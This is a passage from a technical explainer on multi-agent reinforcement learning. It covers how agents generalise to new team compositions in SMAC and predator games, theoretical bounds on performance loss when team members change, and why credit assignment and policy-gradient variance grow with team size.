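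IPPO and MAPPO had small generalisation gaps as well, but they performed worse overall. The researchers suspect that both methods ignored the capability information. A policy that does poorly everywhere has a small gap, so the gap is informative only alongside the score.

The second experiment tested the agents in teams that included a strength of 4, which they had not seen in training. They trained in the teams (1, 2, 2, 3), (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 1), then played in (1, 1, 1, 4), (1, 1, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 3, 4). This time, agents with capability information did slightly worse than agents without it, and their generalisation gap was larger. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the agents had not properly learned what the numbers meant and probably treated the unfamiliar ones as noise.

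The prey also changed, to health 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the two experiments differ in more than the new strength. Comparing agents with and without the information is still fair, since both faced the same teams and prey. The paper gives these results in graphs, without a table of scores, and describes the reversal in the second experiment as slight.

### Ten-unit armies

Mahajan and colleagues then used a modified version of SMAC with teams of ten. Each of the game's three races, Terran, Zerg and Protoss, supplied three unit types. The enemy always had the same mix of units as the agents, so a near-perfect win rate should have been possible with every mix.

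In the standard version, agents trained on mixes of one, two or three types and were tested on mixes held back from training. In the hard version, every training team had exactly two types, while most test teams had all three and the rest had only one.

| Race | Standard: training mixes | Standard: test mixes | Hard: training mixes | Hard: test mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 22 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
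| Zerg | 27 | 8 | 21 | 14 |
| Protoss | 27 | 8 | 21 | 14 |

Ten units of three types can form 66 mixes, so the standard version trained on between a third and two-fifths of them. The number of possible teams therefore grows only modestly here, and the agents had encountered each unit type in training.

Knowing their teammates' types gave the agents little advantage over five seeds for each setting, especially in the hard version, and win rates were still low. This may be partly because the input identified each type by a 1 in one of three positions, which distinguishes a marine from a medivac but doesn't indicate that one shoots and the other heals. Mahajan and colleagues suggest replacing these labels with learned descriptions that the network can combine.

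In other scenarios, the researchers kept the types the same and reduced some units' accuracy or health, by a total equivalent to losing one unit. With three units, the accuracies might be 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Capability information did help in these scenarios. Changes in accuracy were easier to handle than changes of type, probably because familiar tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy still work when some units miss more often.

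The low win rates with mixed types came from the difficulty of learning to play with many teams as well as from poor transfer to unfamiliar ones. The same algorithms comfortably solve the original SMAC scenarios, but here they struggled even with mixes they had trained on.

### Changing the team in every battle

Ellis and colleagues built this variety into SMACv2, their 2022 successor to SMAC. It draws each army's unit types at random before every battle, randomises the starting positions, and gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. The policies that ignored their observations failed in every scenario. QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and a fourth algorithm, QPLEX, won roughly half their battles against equal armies after 10 million training steps. They won very few when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. These results come from only three seeds.

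SMACv2 uses the same probabilities for unit types in training and testing, so it does not specifically test teams that the agents have never met. Five units of three types can form only 21 mixes, and most of these should appear many times during training. Twenty units can form 231 mixes, yet Ellis and colleagues found no consistent increase in difficulty as teams grew from five units to 20. The number of possible teams is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low win rates. The random starting positions also contributed. Too little training may be another reason, because MAPPO was still improving in several scenarios when training stopped.

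## Can theory bound the loss when a team changes?

Before swapping one robot for another, an operator might want a guarantee that the team's performance will drop by no more than a certain amount. Mahajan and colleagues prove such guarantees for a simplified model of how capabilities affect a task, but the guarantees are very loose. The model is still useful because it shows how a huge number of different teams can reduce to a small number of different problems, and what must be true of a task for that to happen.

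### Successor features

The model builds on a technique for a single agent whose goals change while its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a robot gathers wood, stone and water, and their prices change every day. Its reward in state $s$ is $\phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the amounts gathered and $w$ lists the prices. The *successor features* of a policy $\pi$, written $\psi^\pi$, are the total amounts the robot will gather on average from now on, with later amounts discounted. The policy's value is then

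$$V^\pi(s) = \psi^\pi(s)^\top w$$

If a policy will gather 5 units of wood, 2 of stone and no water, and the prices are 1, 3 and 2, its value is 11. If the prices change to 2, 1 and 2, its value becomes 12, and the robot can work this out without trying the policy again.

A robot with several stored policies can also combine them. For each possible action and each stored policy, it calculates the value of taking that action and then following that policy. It picks the action with the highest value. Zhao and Li (2026) explain in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* that this is attractive because, for a single agent, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored one, whatever the prices.

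### A team as a weighted average

In Mahajan and colleagues' model, capabilities play roughly the part of the prices. Each agent $i$ has a capability vector $c_i$, whose $d$ entries sum to one, and an *influence weight* $a_i$, which is its share of the team's influence over the task. The shares also sum to one. Rewards and transition probabilities are

$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, c_i^\top W_R\, s, \qquad P_{\mathcal{T}}(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, c_i^\top W_P(s', s, \mathbf{u})$$

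The state $s$ is a list of numbers. The matrix $W_R$ converts it into $d$ rewards, one for each capability, which are the rewards a team with only that capability would receive. $W_P$ does the same for the probability of moving to state $s'$. A team with a mix of capabilities gets a weighted average of these values. For example, suppose that in some state a purely fast team would earn 0.2 and a purely strong team 0.8. Two equally influential agents with (speed, strength) of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) average (0.7, 0.3), so their team earns 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

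A team's capabilities therefore affect its rewards and transition probabilities only through their weighted average, $\bar{c} = \sum_i a_i c_i$, so two teams of the same size with the same average have the same best joint policies. For example, a pair of specialists with capabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) is equivalent to a pair of generalists, each with capabilities (0.5, 0.5).

This greatly reduces the number of distinct problems. With four capabilities, 286 different vectors have entries that are multiples of 0.1 and sum to one. If each vector is a type of agent, there are about 285 million unordered teams of four, but if the members have equal influence, these teams have only 12,341 different averages. There are about 10³¹ teams of twenty, but they have only about 1.4 million different averages. If it's enough to match each entry of the average to within 0.1, 286 representative averages will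 do for either team size. With $d$ capabilities, the averages fill a space of $d-1$ dimensions, so at a given level of precision the number of distinct problems depends on the number of capabilities and not on the size of the team.

The model has to leave out a lot to get this result. It doesn't connect an agent's capabilities to its own actions. If a strong agent and a weak one with equal influence swapped places, every joint action would have the same effects as before, so an attack by the weak one alone would succeed as often as an attack by the strong one alone. The model also gives larger teams no advantage for their size, because the influence weights always sum to one. A team of two hundred earns the same reward in a given state as a team of two with the same average. That might suit a reward such as average output per member, but a warehouse that lost half its robots would presumably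 move fewer parcels.

### The bounds

When two teams have different averages, their best achievable values may differ. Mahajan and colleagues prove that for teams $x$ and $y$

$$\left|V^*_x - V^*_y\right| \le K\,\Psi, \qquad K = \frac{s_{max} + \gamma\, d\, V_{mid}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\Psi$ measures the distance between the teams:

$$\Psi = \Big|\sum_i a^x_i (c^x_i - c^y_i)\Big|_\infty + \Big|\sum_i (a^x_i - a^y_i)\, c^y_i\Big|_\infty$$

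The bars with the subscript $\infty$ mean the largest absolute value of any entry. The first term covers changes in capability and the second covers changes in influence. If the influence weights stay the same, $\Psi$ is the largest difference between the two averages in any one capability.

The constant $K$ comes from following a small difference through the task. At each step, the rewards differ by at most $s_{max}\Psi$, where $s_{max}$ is the largest sum, over all states, of the absolute values of the $d$ rewards in $W_R s$. The transition probabilities differ by at most $d\,\Psi$ in total. Ending up in different states adds at most $V_{mid}$ to the loss per unit of that difference, where $V_{mid}$ is half of the highest optimal value in team $y$'s task. These losses can recur at every later step, which accounts for the $1-\gamma$ in the denominator. The other $\gamma$ comes from a technical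 step involving the starting state.

The other bounds follow from this one. The table gives them for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, $s_{max} = 1$, $d = 4$ and $V_{mid} = 5$, so $K = (1 + 18)/0.09$, or about 211. All members have equal influence, and every change, gap or error in capability is 0.1. Since the reward is at most 1 per step, no team's value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Change | Bound | Team of 4 | Team of 20 |
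|---|---|---|---|
| Replace member $i$: change in the best achievable value | $K a_i$ × change in capability | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Replace member $i$ but keep the old policy: loss | twice the above | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Remove a member | $K$ × its influence × its distance from the others' average | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Add a member | $K$ × its influence × its distance from the old average | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Misjudge every member's capabilities | $2K$ × largest error | 42.2 | 42.2 |

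As teams get larger, the number of possible teams grows, but replacing one member matters less because each member has a smaller share of the influence. This assumes that influence is spread evenly. If one member of the team of twenty had half the influence, the bound for replacing it would be 10.6.

Keeping the old policy doubles the bound because the difference between the two teams counts twice, once for the change in the best achievable performance and once for the change in the old policy's performance.

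In this model, removing a member whose capabilities equal the average of the others causes no loss. The proof represents removal by setting the member's influence to zero, but the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ still includes that member's action. The bound therefore holds for a robot that has actually left the team only if its action would have made no difference.

Misjudging capabilities has the worst bound. A larger team doesn't help, because in the worst case the errors all point in the same direction and don't average out.

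### What a designer can do with these numbers

Two of the bounds for the team of four are larger than 10, so they guarantee nothing. Even the substitution bound allows a loss of more than half the maximum value after a small change to one member. The bounds loosen quickly as the discount factor approaches one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $V_{mid}$ of 50, the substitution bound is about 503, though the maximum value is 100.

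Some of this looseness comes from the proof. If a substitution moves 0.1 from one capability to another and leaves the other two unchanged, the entries change by 0.2 in total, but the proof allows for a change of 0.1 in each of the four, or 0.4 in total. Using the actual total, and comparing the starting values directly to avoid the extra division by $\gamma$, reduces the bound from 5.3 to 2.5, which is still a quarter of the maximum.

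The transition probabilities contribute 18 of the 19 in the numerator of $K$, so they account for almost all of the bound. If capabilities affected only rewards, the bound for replacing one member in four would be about 0.28. It is therefore useful to check whether a new member changes only the team's reward for an outcome or also how likely each outcome is. The bound also depends on the influence of the member being replaced and its distance from the average, so these are worth checking too. A substitution with a larger bound may still do less harm, so the formulas cannot be used to rank substitutions by their actual loss.

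Mahajan and colleagues also consider an ideal policy that recognises the team and acts as the best policy for the most similar team in the training distribution would. Its loss is at most $2K$ times the distance to that team. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 in the example, some known team's average must lie within about 0.0024 of the new one in every capability. An evenly spaced grid that fine has about 5.4 million points. This number doesn't grow with team size, but it is still far too many teams to train. (A grid this fine is sufficient, and may be much more than necessary.)

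All of these results assume that agents see the full state. The results on reusing a policy also assume that the policy was optimal for its original team. Most trained agents meet neither assumption, and a designer would rarely know the influence weights or the matrices in advance.

### Checking the bounds on a grid

Mahajan and colleagues tested three of the bounds in a game called fruit forage, in which four agents visit four kinds of fruit tree on an 8×8 grid. An agent's capabilities in this game are how useful each kind of fruit is to it. One team mostly valued the third and fourth kinds, and another mostly valued the first and second. They trained agents with QMIX for a million steps and compared the two teams' returns. They then gave the first team the second team's policy. In a separate test, they removed the only member of a third team that valued the fourth kind of fruit.

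All three differences stayed within their bounds. The gap between the two teams' returns was well below its bound, while the bounds for transferring a policy and for removing a member were fairly tight. The loss from using the other team's policy varied during training, perhaps because that policy became increasingly specialised to its own team.

The tight fit is less surprising given that capabilities in this game determine the value of fruit and apparently don't affect how anyone moves. The test therefore covers rewards but not transitions, which dominate the worked example. It also uses learned policies in place of optimal ones. The proof assumes that the vectors sum to one, but those of the first two teams sum to between 1.45 and 3.55, although the part of the proof that deals with rewards doesn't need this assumption.

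### When capabilities interact

If a task is only nearly linear, the bounds still hold with an extra term. In the worked example, errors of 0.01 in the reward and 0.01 in the transition probabilities (summed over all next states) would increase the bound on the difference between two teams by about 1.2.

Another version allows curved relationships between capabilities and rewards, provided that a small change in capability never causes a sudden jump. If member $i$'s capabilities change by some amount, the weights that determine the reward may change by at most $L_i$ times that amount, which makes them *Lipschitz*. When capabilities affect only rewards, the bound becomes

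$$\left|V^*_x - V^*_y\right| \le \frac{s_{max} \sum_i L_i \left|c^x_i - c^y_i\right|_\infty}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

The differences now add up instead of cancelling, so teams with equal averages no longer have to be equivalent. With $L_i = 0.5$ for each member, the bound on the difference between the pair of specialists and the pair of generalists is 5.6, up from zero in the linear model. Neither version fits the predator game well, because whether a capture succeeds depends on whether the team's combined strength reaches a threshold.

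The most general rewards that Mahajan and colleagues consider are polynomials, in which members' capabilities multiply one another:

$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(s) = \Big(\sum_{m} b_m\; c_1^{m_1} c_2^{m_2} \cdots c_n^{m_n}\Big)^{\top} W_R\, s$$

Each $m$ is a list of powers, one per member, which are whole numbers from zero upwards and add up to at most $k$. The powers and products apply to each capability separately, and no coefficient $b_m$ is larger than $\alpha$ in size. The number $k$ is the *interaction order*. At order 1 each member contributes separately, at order 2 pairs can matter, and at order 10 the reward may depend on ten members at once. If one member's capabilities change by at most $\delta$, the paper's bound on the change in reward is

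$$\alpha\,\delta\, s_{max} \sum_{j=0}^{k} j\,2^{j-1}$$

which grows as $k2^k$. The sum is 1 at order 1, 5 at order 2, 17 at order 3 and 9,217 at order 10.

These figures are too low for larger teams because the count leaves out the number of agents. In a team of four with order 2, the changed member appears once by itself, once squared and once with each of its three teammates. The first term can change the reward by up to about $\alpha\delta s_{max}$, the squared term by twice that, and the three teammate terms together by three times that, so the total is 6 times $\alpha\delta s_{max}$, not 5. Counting every term gives $\binom{n+k}{n+1}$, or 22 for a team of twenty at order 2. So once capabilities interact, the bound grows with team size as well as with interaction order, unless the coefficients shrink as the team grows.

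A large upper bound doesn't prove that generalisation is hard, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge. The reward might hardly change. But some tasks with a high interaction order are hard. Suppose a machine has ten stations, and each needs either a welder or an electrician, but nobody knows which. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to staff it. Running the machine earns 1 per step if all ten stations have the right person and nothing otherwise. Any team can work by hand instead, which earns 0.5.

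If agents train in 100 of these teams, there is about a 90% chance that the right one is not among them. Working by hand is then best in every team they train in, so they have no reason to start the machine when they are later placed in the right team, and that team earns half of what it could. The agents can't identify the right team by its average capability either. If it has six welders, 209 other teams have the same average. No learning algorithm can solve this problem, because agents can learn nothing about the right team from the wrong teams' results except that it is a different one. Averaged over all 1,024 teams, though, the loss is less than 0.0005 per step.

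In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove that a single agent can, in the worst case, need an impractical number of queries to learn to perform well across several environments. This holds even when the environments have very similar rewards and transition probabilities, share an optimal policy, and are each easy to solve separately. The result doesn't contradict the transfer bound above, which guarantees little unless the environments are extremely close. They also give a stronger similarity condition under which efficient generalisation is possible.

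Later theory describes interactions in more detail. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write a team's value as a weighted sum with one term for every non-empty subset of its members. If a ground vehicle and a boat can cross a river only together, the two single terms are zero and the term for the pair is one. The sum can also represent the ten-station machine, but a team of twenty has 1,048,575 terms, or 210 if only single members and pairs matter. The formula doesn't by itself bound the loss when a member changes.

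### When each agent chooses for itself

The bounds so far treat the team as a single decision-maker that adopts a whole joint policy. Zhao and Li prove that if each agent instead keeps its own store of policies and combines them by the single-agent method described earlier, the team can do worse than every stored joint policy. This can happen even if each agent's reward depends only on its own actions. An agent's stored values come from when its teammates followed particular policies, so they are out of date if the teammates recombine their policies too.

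They tested this with two agents gathering resources on a 5×5 grid for 40 steps. In one version both agents wanted the same region, and the researchers varied the probability that agents heading for the same cell would collide.

| Probability of collision | Whole team switches together | Each agent combines separately | Learned combination | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
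| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

Letting each agent choose separately works best when the agents can't get in each other's way, but performs very badly when they always collide. Part of this drop in performance comes from a collision penalty that the stored values leave out. Switching the whole team to one stored joint policy at a time is provably safe, but it can't give different agents new combinations of goals. The learned combination adds a small network that chooses a stored policy for each agent based on the whole situation, and it performs about as well as retraining.

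In these experiments, Zhao and Li change the agents' goals but keep their capabilities fixed. The same problem should arise when someone assembles a team from agents trained in other teams, since their stored values also depend on teammates who are no longer there. The agents can again safely choose their actions separately if their stored values remain correct after recombination and their individually best actions are also jointly best.

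### Large groups of similar agents

The most favourable guarantees apply when all the agents are alike and only their number changes. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard approach, which replaces a large population with one representative agent and the distribution of everyone's states. In a warehouse of identical robots, each robot would need to know what fraction of the others is in each aisle, but not which ones. For cooperative teams of $N$ identical agents, *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) gives a bound on the approximation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bound is ten times smaller for 10,000 agents than for 100.

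*Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) extends this to two competing teams. It gives conditions under which a policy trained with smaller teams keeps its guarantee in larger ones, as long as the ratio of the two teams' sizes stays the same. These guarantees again require that small changes in the distribution have small effects. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, policies trained with 1,000 agents also worked in larger populations, and the results varied less from run to run as the population grew.

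Real fleets often mix several kinds of agent. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, sort unlike players into groups and treat the members of each group as identical. Their error bound has one part that generally shrinks as the groups get larger, and another that depends on how much the members of a group differ. Using more groups makes each one more uniform but also smaller, so the best number of groups balances the two parts. Their players compete as individuals, and the bound limits how much a player could gain on average by changing its own strategy, so it doesn't directly give the loss of a cooperative team. *Multitask LQG Control* (2026) studies a single controller that must handle several linear systems with random noise. Its bound for unseen systems likewise depends on how different the training systems were, and also on how many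 there were.

A team of four or five specialists benefits least from these results. It has no large group of similar agents to average over, and replacing one member can remove a skill that nobody else has.

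## Why is it harder to tell who contributed in a larger team?

Most of the guarantees above assume someone already has optimal policies. But agents first have to learn them, and when they share a reward, each agent must work out how much its actions contributed to it. This problem, known as *credit assignment*, gets harder as the team grows, even if its membership never changes. How much harder depends on how the agents' actions combine.

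### Two small games

In an additive game, each of $n$ agents has two actions, one of which adds 1 to the shared reward while the other subtracts 1. The agents don't know which is which, and at first they choose at random. To find out, an agent can compare its average reward after each action. The true difference is 2, however large the team is. But every teammate also adds or subtracts 1, so the reward varies around the agent's own contribution with a variance of $n-1$. After $k$ trials of each action, the standard error of the measured difference is

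$$\sqrt{\frac{2(n-1)}{k}}$$

For a standard error of 0.5, the agent needs $8(n-1)$ trials per action. That is 8 with two agents and 792 with a hundred.

All the agents can learn from the same trials, so the total number of trials the team needs grows no faster than the number each agent needs. A central learner that recorded everyone's actions could treat each trial as an equation and solve for each agent's effect, but finding a hundred unknown effects would generally still take about a hundred trials. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that in the worst case, any algorithm that relies only on a global reward needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents.

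In an all-or-nothing game, the reward is 1 if every agent picks the correct one of its two actions, and 0 otherwise. An agent's choice affects the reward only when all its teammates choose correctly, which happens in an average of 1 in $2^{n-1}$ trials if they choose at random. With ten agents, that is 1 in 512. Measuring the effect of an agent's choice as precisely as in the additive game, with a standard error a quarter of the effect's size, takes $16(2^{n-1}-1)$ trials per action.

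| Agents | Trials per action, additive | Trials per action, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 72 | 8,176 |
| 20 | 152 | 8,388,592 |
| 100 | 792 | about 10³¹ |

Real tasks often mix the two. In the predator game, three predators of strength 1 can capture a health-3 prey only if they all try at the same step. If each picks one of its six actions at random, they capture it in 1 of 216 steps, and any one predator's attempt would decide the outcome in 1 of 36, when the other two both try. Captures elsewhere on the grid also add to the shared reward, as in the additive game.

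### The policy gradient

Many learning algorithms, including IPPO and MAPPO, adjust a policy by estimating its *policy gradient*. This is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ (the weights of its network) would increase the average return $J$ fastest. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the derivation. The average return is an average over every possible course $\tau$ of the game, each with a probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ and a return $r(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

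$$\nabla J = \int \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) \right]$$

The probability of a course is a product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each action and of each transition. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the agent's own action probabilities depend on its parameters, so all the other terms disappear. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from experience without knowing how the environment works. For agent $i$ in a team, the result is

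$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, \mathbf{u}_t)\, \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(u^i_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$ is the average return after the team takes joint action $\mathbf{u}$ in state $s$. The simplest method, REINFORCE, replaces $Q$ with the return that actually followed. The gradient of the logarithm depends only on the agent's own action, but the return that multiplies it depends on everyone's. This is how cross-agent noise gets into the learning signal.

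In the additive game, let $\theta^i$ be the probability that agent $i$ picks the action that adds 1, starting at 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action is then 2 after that action and −2 after the other. Multiplying this by the shared reward gives an estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, with a mean of 2 and a variance of $4(n-1)$. The standard deviation equals the mean with two agents and is about ten times the mean with a hundred.

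### Why the variance grows linearly

Kuba and colleagues showed how this variance builds up in general. They start from the *advantage* of a joint action, $A(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - V(s)$, which is how much better it is than the team's average behaviour in that state. If we reveal the agents' actions one at a time, each one changes the expected return a little, and these changes add up to the advantage:

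$$A(s, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^i\big(s, \mathbf{u}^{1:i-1}, u^i\big)$$

Each term is the change in expected reward when agent $i$'s action becomes known, given the actions of agents 1 to $i-1$. Suppose three agents all choose correctly in the all-or-nothing game. The expected reward starts at 1/8 and rises to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The changes of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 add up to the advantage, 7/8. The order doesn't affect the total, but the last agent always gets the largest share, so this isn't a fair way to divide credit.

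It is a good way to divide variance, though, because the terms are uncorrelated:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[A(s,\mathbf{u})\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}^{1:i-1}}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{u^i}\big[A^i(s, \mathbf{u}^{1:i-1}, u^i)\big]\Big]$$

In the three-agent game, the terms are 1/64, 2/64 and 4/64, which add up to the variance of the reward, 7/64. Kuba and colleagues replace each term with the variance of the agent's *local advantage*, which is how much its action changes the expected return when everyone else's action is already known. This treats every agent as if it came last, so the sum becomes an upper bound, which is 12/64 in this game.

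The main theorem compares two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient. The centralised estimate $g_C^i$ uses $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, which depends on the whole joint action. The decentralised estimate $g_D^i$ uses $Q^i(s, u^i)$, which averages over what the teammates might do. Both have the same mean, but their variances satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}[g_C^i] - \mathrm{Var}[g_D^i] \;\le\; \frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \ne i} \epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

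Here $B_i$ is the largest possible length of the vector $\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i$, $\epsilon_j$ is the largest absolute local advantage of agent $j$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest of the $\epsilon_j$. The variance of a vector means the sum of the variances of its components.

Because the means are equal, the difference in variance at each step is the average of $\|\nabla \log \pi^i\|^2 (Q - Q^i)^2$. The gap between $Q$ and $Q^i$ comes entirely from the teammates' choices, so the bound on the variance of the advantage contributes one term per teammate. Summing over the steps with weights $\gamma^{2t}$ gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about 50 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

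In the additive game, which lasts one step, $B_i = 2$, every $\epsilon_j = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, so the bound is $4(n-1)$. The decentralised estimate is always exactly 2, so the difference is also $4(n-1)$, and the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

The theorem assumes that both $Q$ and $Q^i$ are known exactly, so it does not show that agents should simply use the decentralised estimate. In practice an agent has to learn $Q^i$ from the same noisy rewards, so the noise affects the learning of $Q^i$ instead of the gradient estimate. In the additive game, learning $Q^i$ takes the $8(n-1)$ trials per action calculated above.

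The theorem also gives only an upper limit, which is linear in $n$ only if $\epsilon$ and $B_i$ don't change with team size. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a lower limit for tasks whose value is a sum of parts, each depending on only some of the agents. Under certain conditions, the centralised estimate has more variance than an estimate that leaves out the parts an agent can't affect, and the difference grows with the variance of those parts. Yang and Liu have since measured linear growth in a congestion game.

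### When the signal disappears

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) give a well-known and much more pessimistic result in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. They consider $N$ agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and estimate the policy gradient from a single trial. They conclude that the estimate points in the right direction (has a positive inner product with the true gradient) with probability proportional to $0.5^N$.

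As stated, the example rewards the agents whenever they all make the same choice. The true gradient at the starting point is then exactly zero, because the benefit of moving towards 1 cancels the benefit of moving towards 0, so there is no right direction. The proof in the appendix instead rewards the agents only when they all choose 1. This is the all-or-nothing game, where the probability is exactly $0.5^N$.

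In the other trials the reward is zero, so the estimate is also zero and the policies don't change. The agents therefore learn slowly, but not in the wrong direction. Using more trials per update helps, but only up to a certain team size. Lowe and colleagues mostly used 1,024 episodes per update in their experiments. With that many trials of the all-or-nothing game, ten agents would get at least one reward 63% of the time, but twenty agents would get one only 0.1% of the time. The success rate also depends heavily on the agents' starting policies. If each of ten agents already chose correctly 90% of the time, the team would succeed in 35% of trials.

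This exponential result is consistent with the linear bound. With ten agents in the all-or-nothing game, the variance of the gradient estimate is about 0.004, far below Kuba and colleagues' bound of 9 on the excess variance. But the true gradient is about 0.002, so the standard deviation of the estimate is 32 times as large as the gradient. In the additive game with ten agents, it is three times as large. In general, the ratio is $\sqrt{2^n - 1}$ in the all-or-nothing game and $\sqrt{n-1}$ in the additive game. As Lowe and colleagues point out, the variance in their example falls as agents are added, but the gradient shrinks faster than the standard deviation.

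In the additive game, by contrast, larger teams are more likely to step in the right direction. A step counts as being in the right direction if the single-trial gradient estimate for the whole team has a positive inner product with the true gradient, which happens unless the reward is exactly zero. A reward of zero is less likely in a larger team, so the probability of a step in the right direction rises from 75% with ten agents to 92% with a hundred. Such a step can still make very little progress, since about 46 of the hundred agents adjust their policies the wrong way in a typical trial.

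Lowe and colleagues recommend a centralised critic, a network that estimates $Q$ from everyone's actions during training, and argue that it reduces variance. Kuba and colleagues' theorem seems to imply the reverse because it makes a different comparison. A centralised critic can be less noisy than raw returns because it averages over everything that happens after the current step. But its estimate still varies with the teammates' current actions, so it has more variance than one based on an exact $Q^i$.

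### How much a shared reward reveals

In the additive game, the shared reward carries less information about one agent's action as the team grows: 1 bit for an agent on its own, 0.5 bits in a team of two, 0.08 in a team of ten and 0.007 in a team of a hundred. In the all-or-nothing game with ten agents, it carries only about 0.001 bits.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studies teams in which each agent earns its own reward and all members then receive the average. It finds that adding teammates can help at first. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn rewards by picking apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no immediate reward itself, but an agent with teammates gets a share of what they earn by picking apples while it cleans. If each teammate has a 30% chance of being in a place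 that gives a reward, the chance that at least one of them is in such a place rises from 30% with one teammate to 96% with nine.

But the agent also gets a share of its teammates' apples when it does nothing useful. To learn that cleaning is worthwhile, it has to notice that the rewards are higher when it cleans, and this is harder in a large team. Radke and colleagues present a theorem that the information in the team's reward falls to zero as the team grows, but their proof has a mistake. They approximate the average reward with a bell curve that gets narrower and treat the curve's entropy as approaching zero, when it actually approaches minus infinity. Rescaling the reward also changes this kind of entropy, even though multiplying an average by the number of agents neither adds nor removes information.

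In the additive game, the entropy of the shared reward rises from 1.5 bits with two agents to 4.4 bits with a hundred, while the information it carries about each agent's action falls. Larger teams therefore do make credit assignment harder in this game, but the theorem doesn't establish that this is true in general.

The experiments generally favoured small teams. One simple game had four states, one of which gave a reward only after an agent had visited another. In this game, single agents achieved 25.2% of the best possible reward and pairs achieved 66.5%. In larger teams, the agents learned nearly the same value for every action. In Cleanup, the average reward was highest with two or four agents. In one team of four, two agents cleaned different halves of the river while the other two picked apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them stayed in the same part of the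 river.

Some of this decline may be due to crowding, since the larger teams had to share the same orchard. Crowding can't explain the results of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent could give up 1 point to give its partner 5. Full cooperation would have earned an average of 4 points per round, but agents in teams of 30 earned about 2, which is what they would have earned by choosing at random. Averaging the reward may have made matters worse, because it shrinks the effect of each agent's action on the reward. The noise shrinks in proportion, but a learning algorithm whose settings don't change with team size may still respond more slowly.

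### Ten billion joint actions

The number of joint actions is a separate problem. With ten agents and ten actions each, a learner that stores a value for every joint action needs ten billion (10¹⁰) entries for each state. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having each agent store only one value and the probabilities of its own ten actions for each state and time step.

At each step $h$, an agent using V-learning picks an action from its current policy, then observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It updates its value for the state it was in:

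$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\big(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\big)$$

Here $t$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$ at step $h$, the learning rate $\alpha_t$ is $(H+1)/(H+t)$ for episodes of $H$ steps, and $\beta_t$ is a bonus that encourages exploration. The agent then updates its policy with an *adversarial bandit algorithm*, a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs may change arbitrarily. It does nearly as well as the best fixed option in hindsight, though the agent observes only the payoff of the option it chose. Because the method allows for changing payoffs, the agent doesn't need a separate entry for each combination of its teammates' actions.

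The guarantees are about equilibria in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own behaviour. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states, and $A$ is the largest number of actions any one agent has.

| Solution concept | What no agent can gain from | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Committing in advance to a different policy | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
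| Correlated equilibrium | Changing its action after learning which one the joint policy assigns it | $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Nash equilibrium | Changing its policy when all agents choose independently | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$, only for two players with opposite interests |

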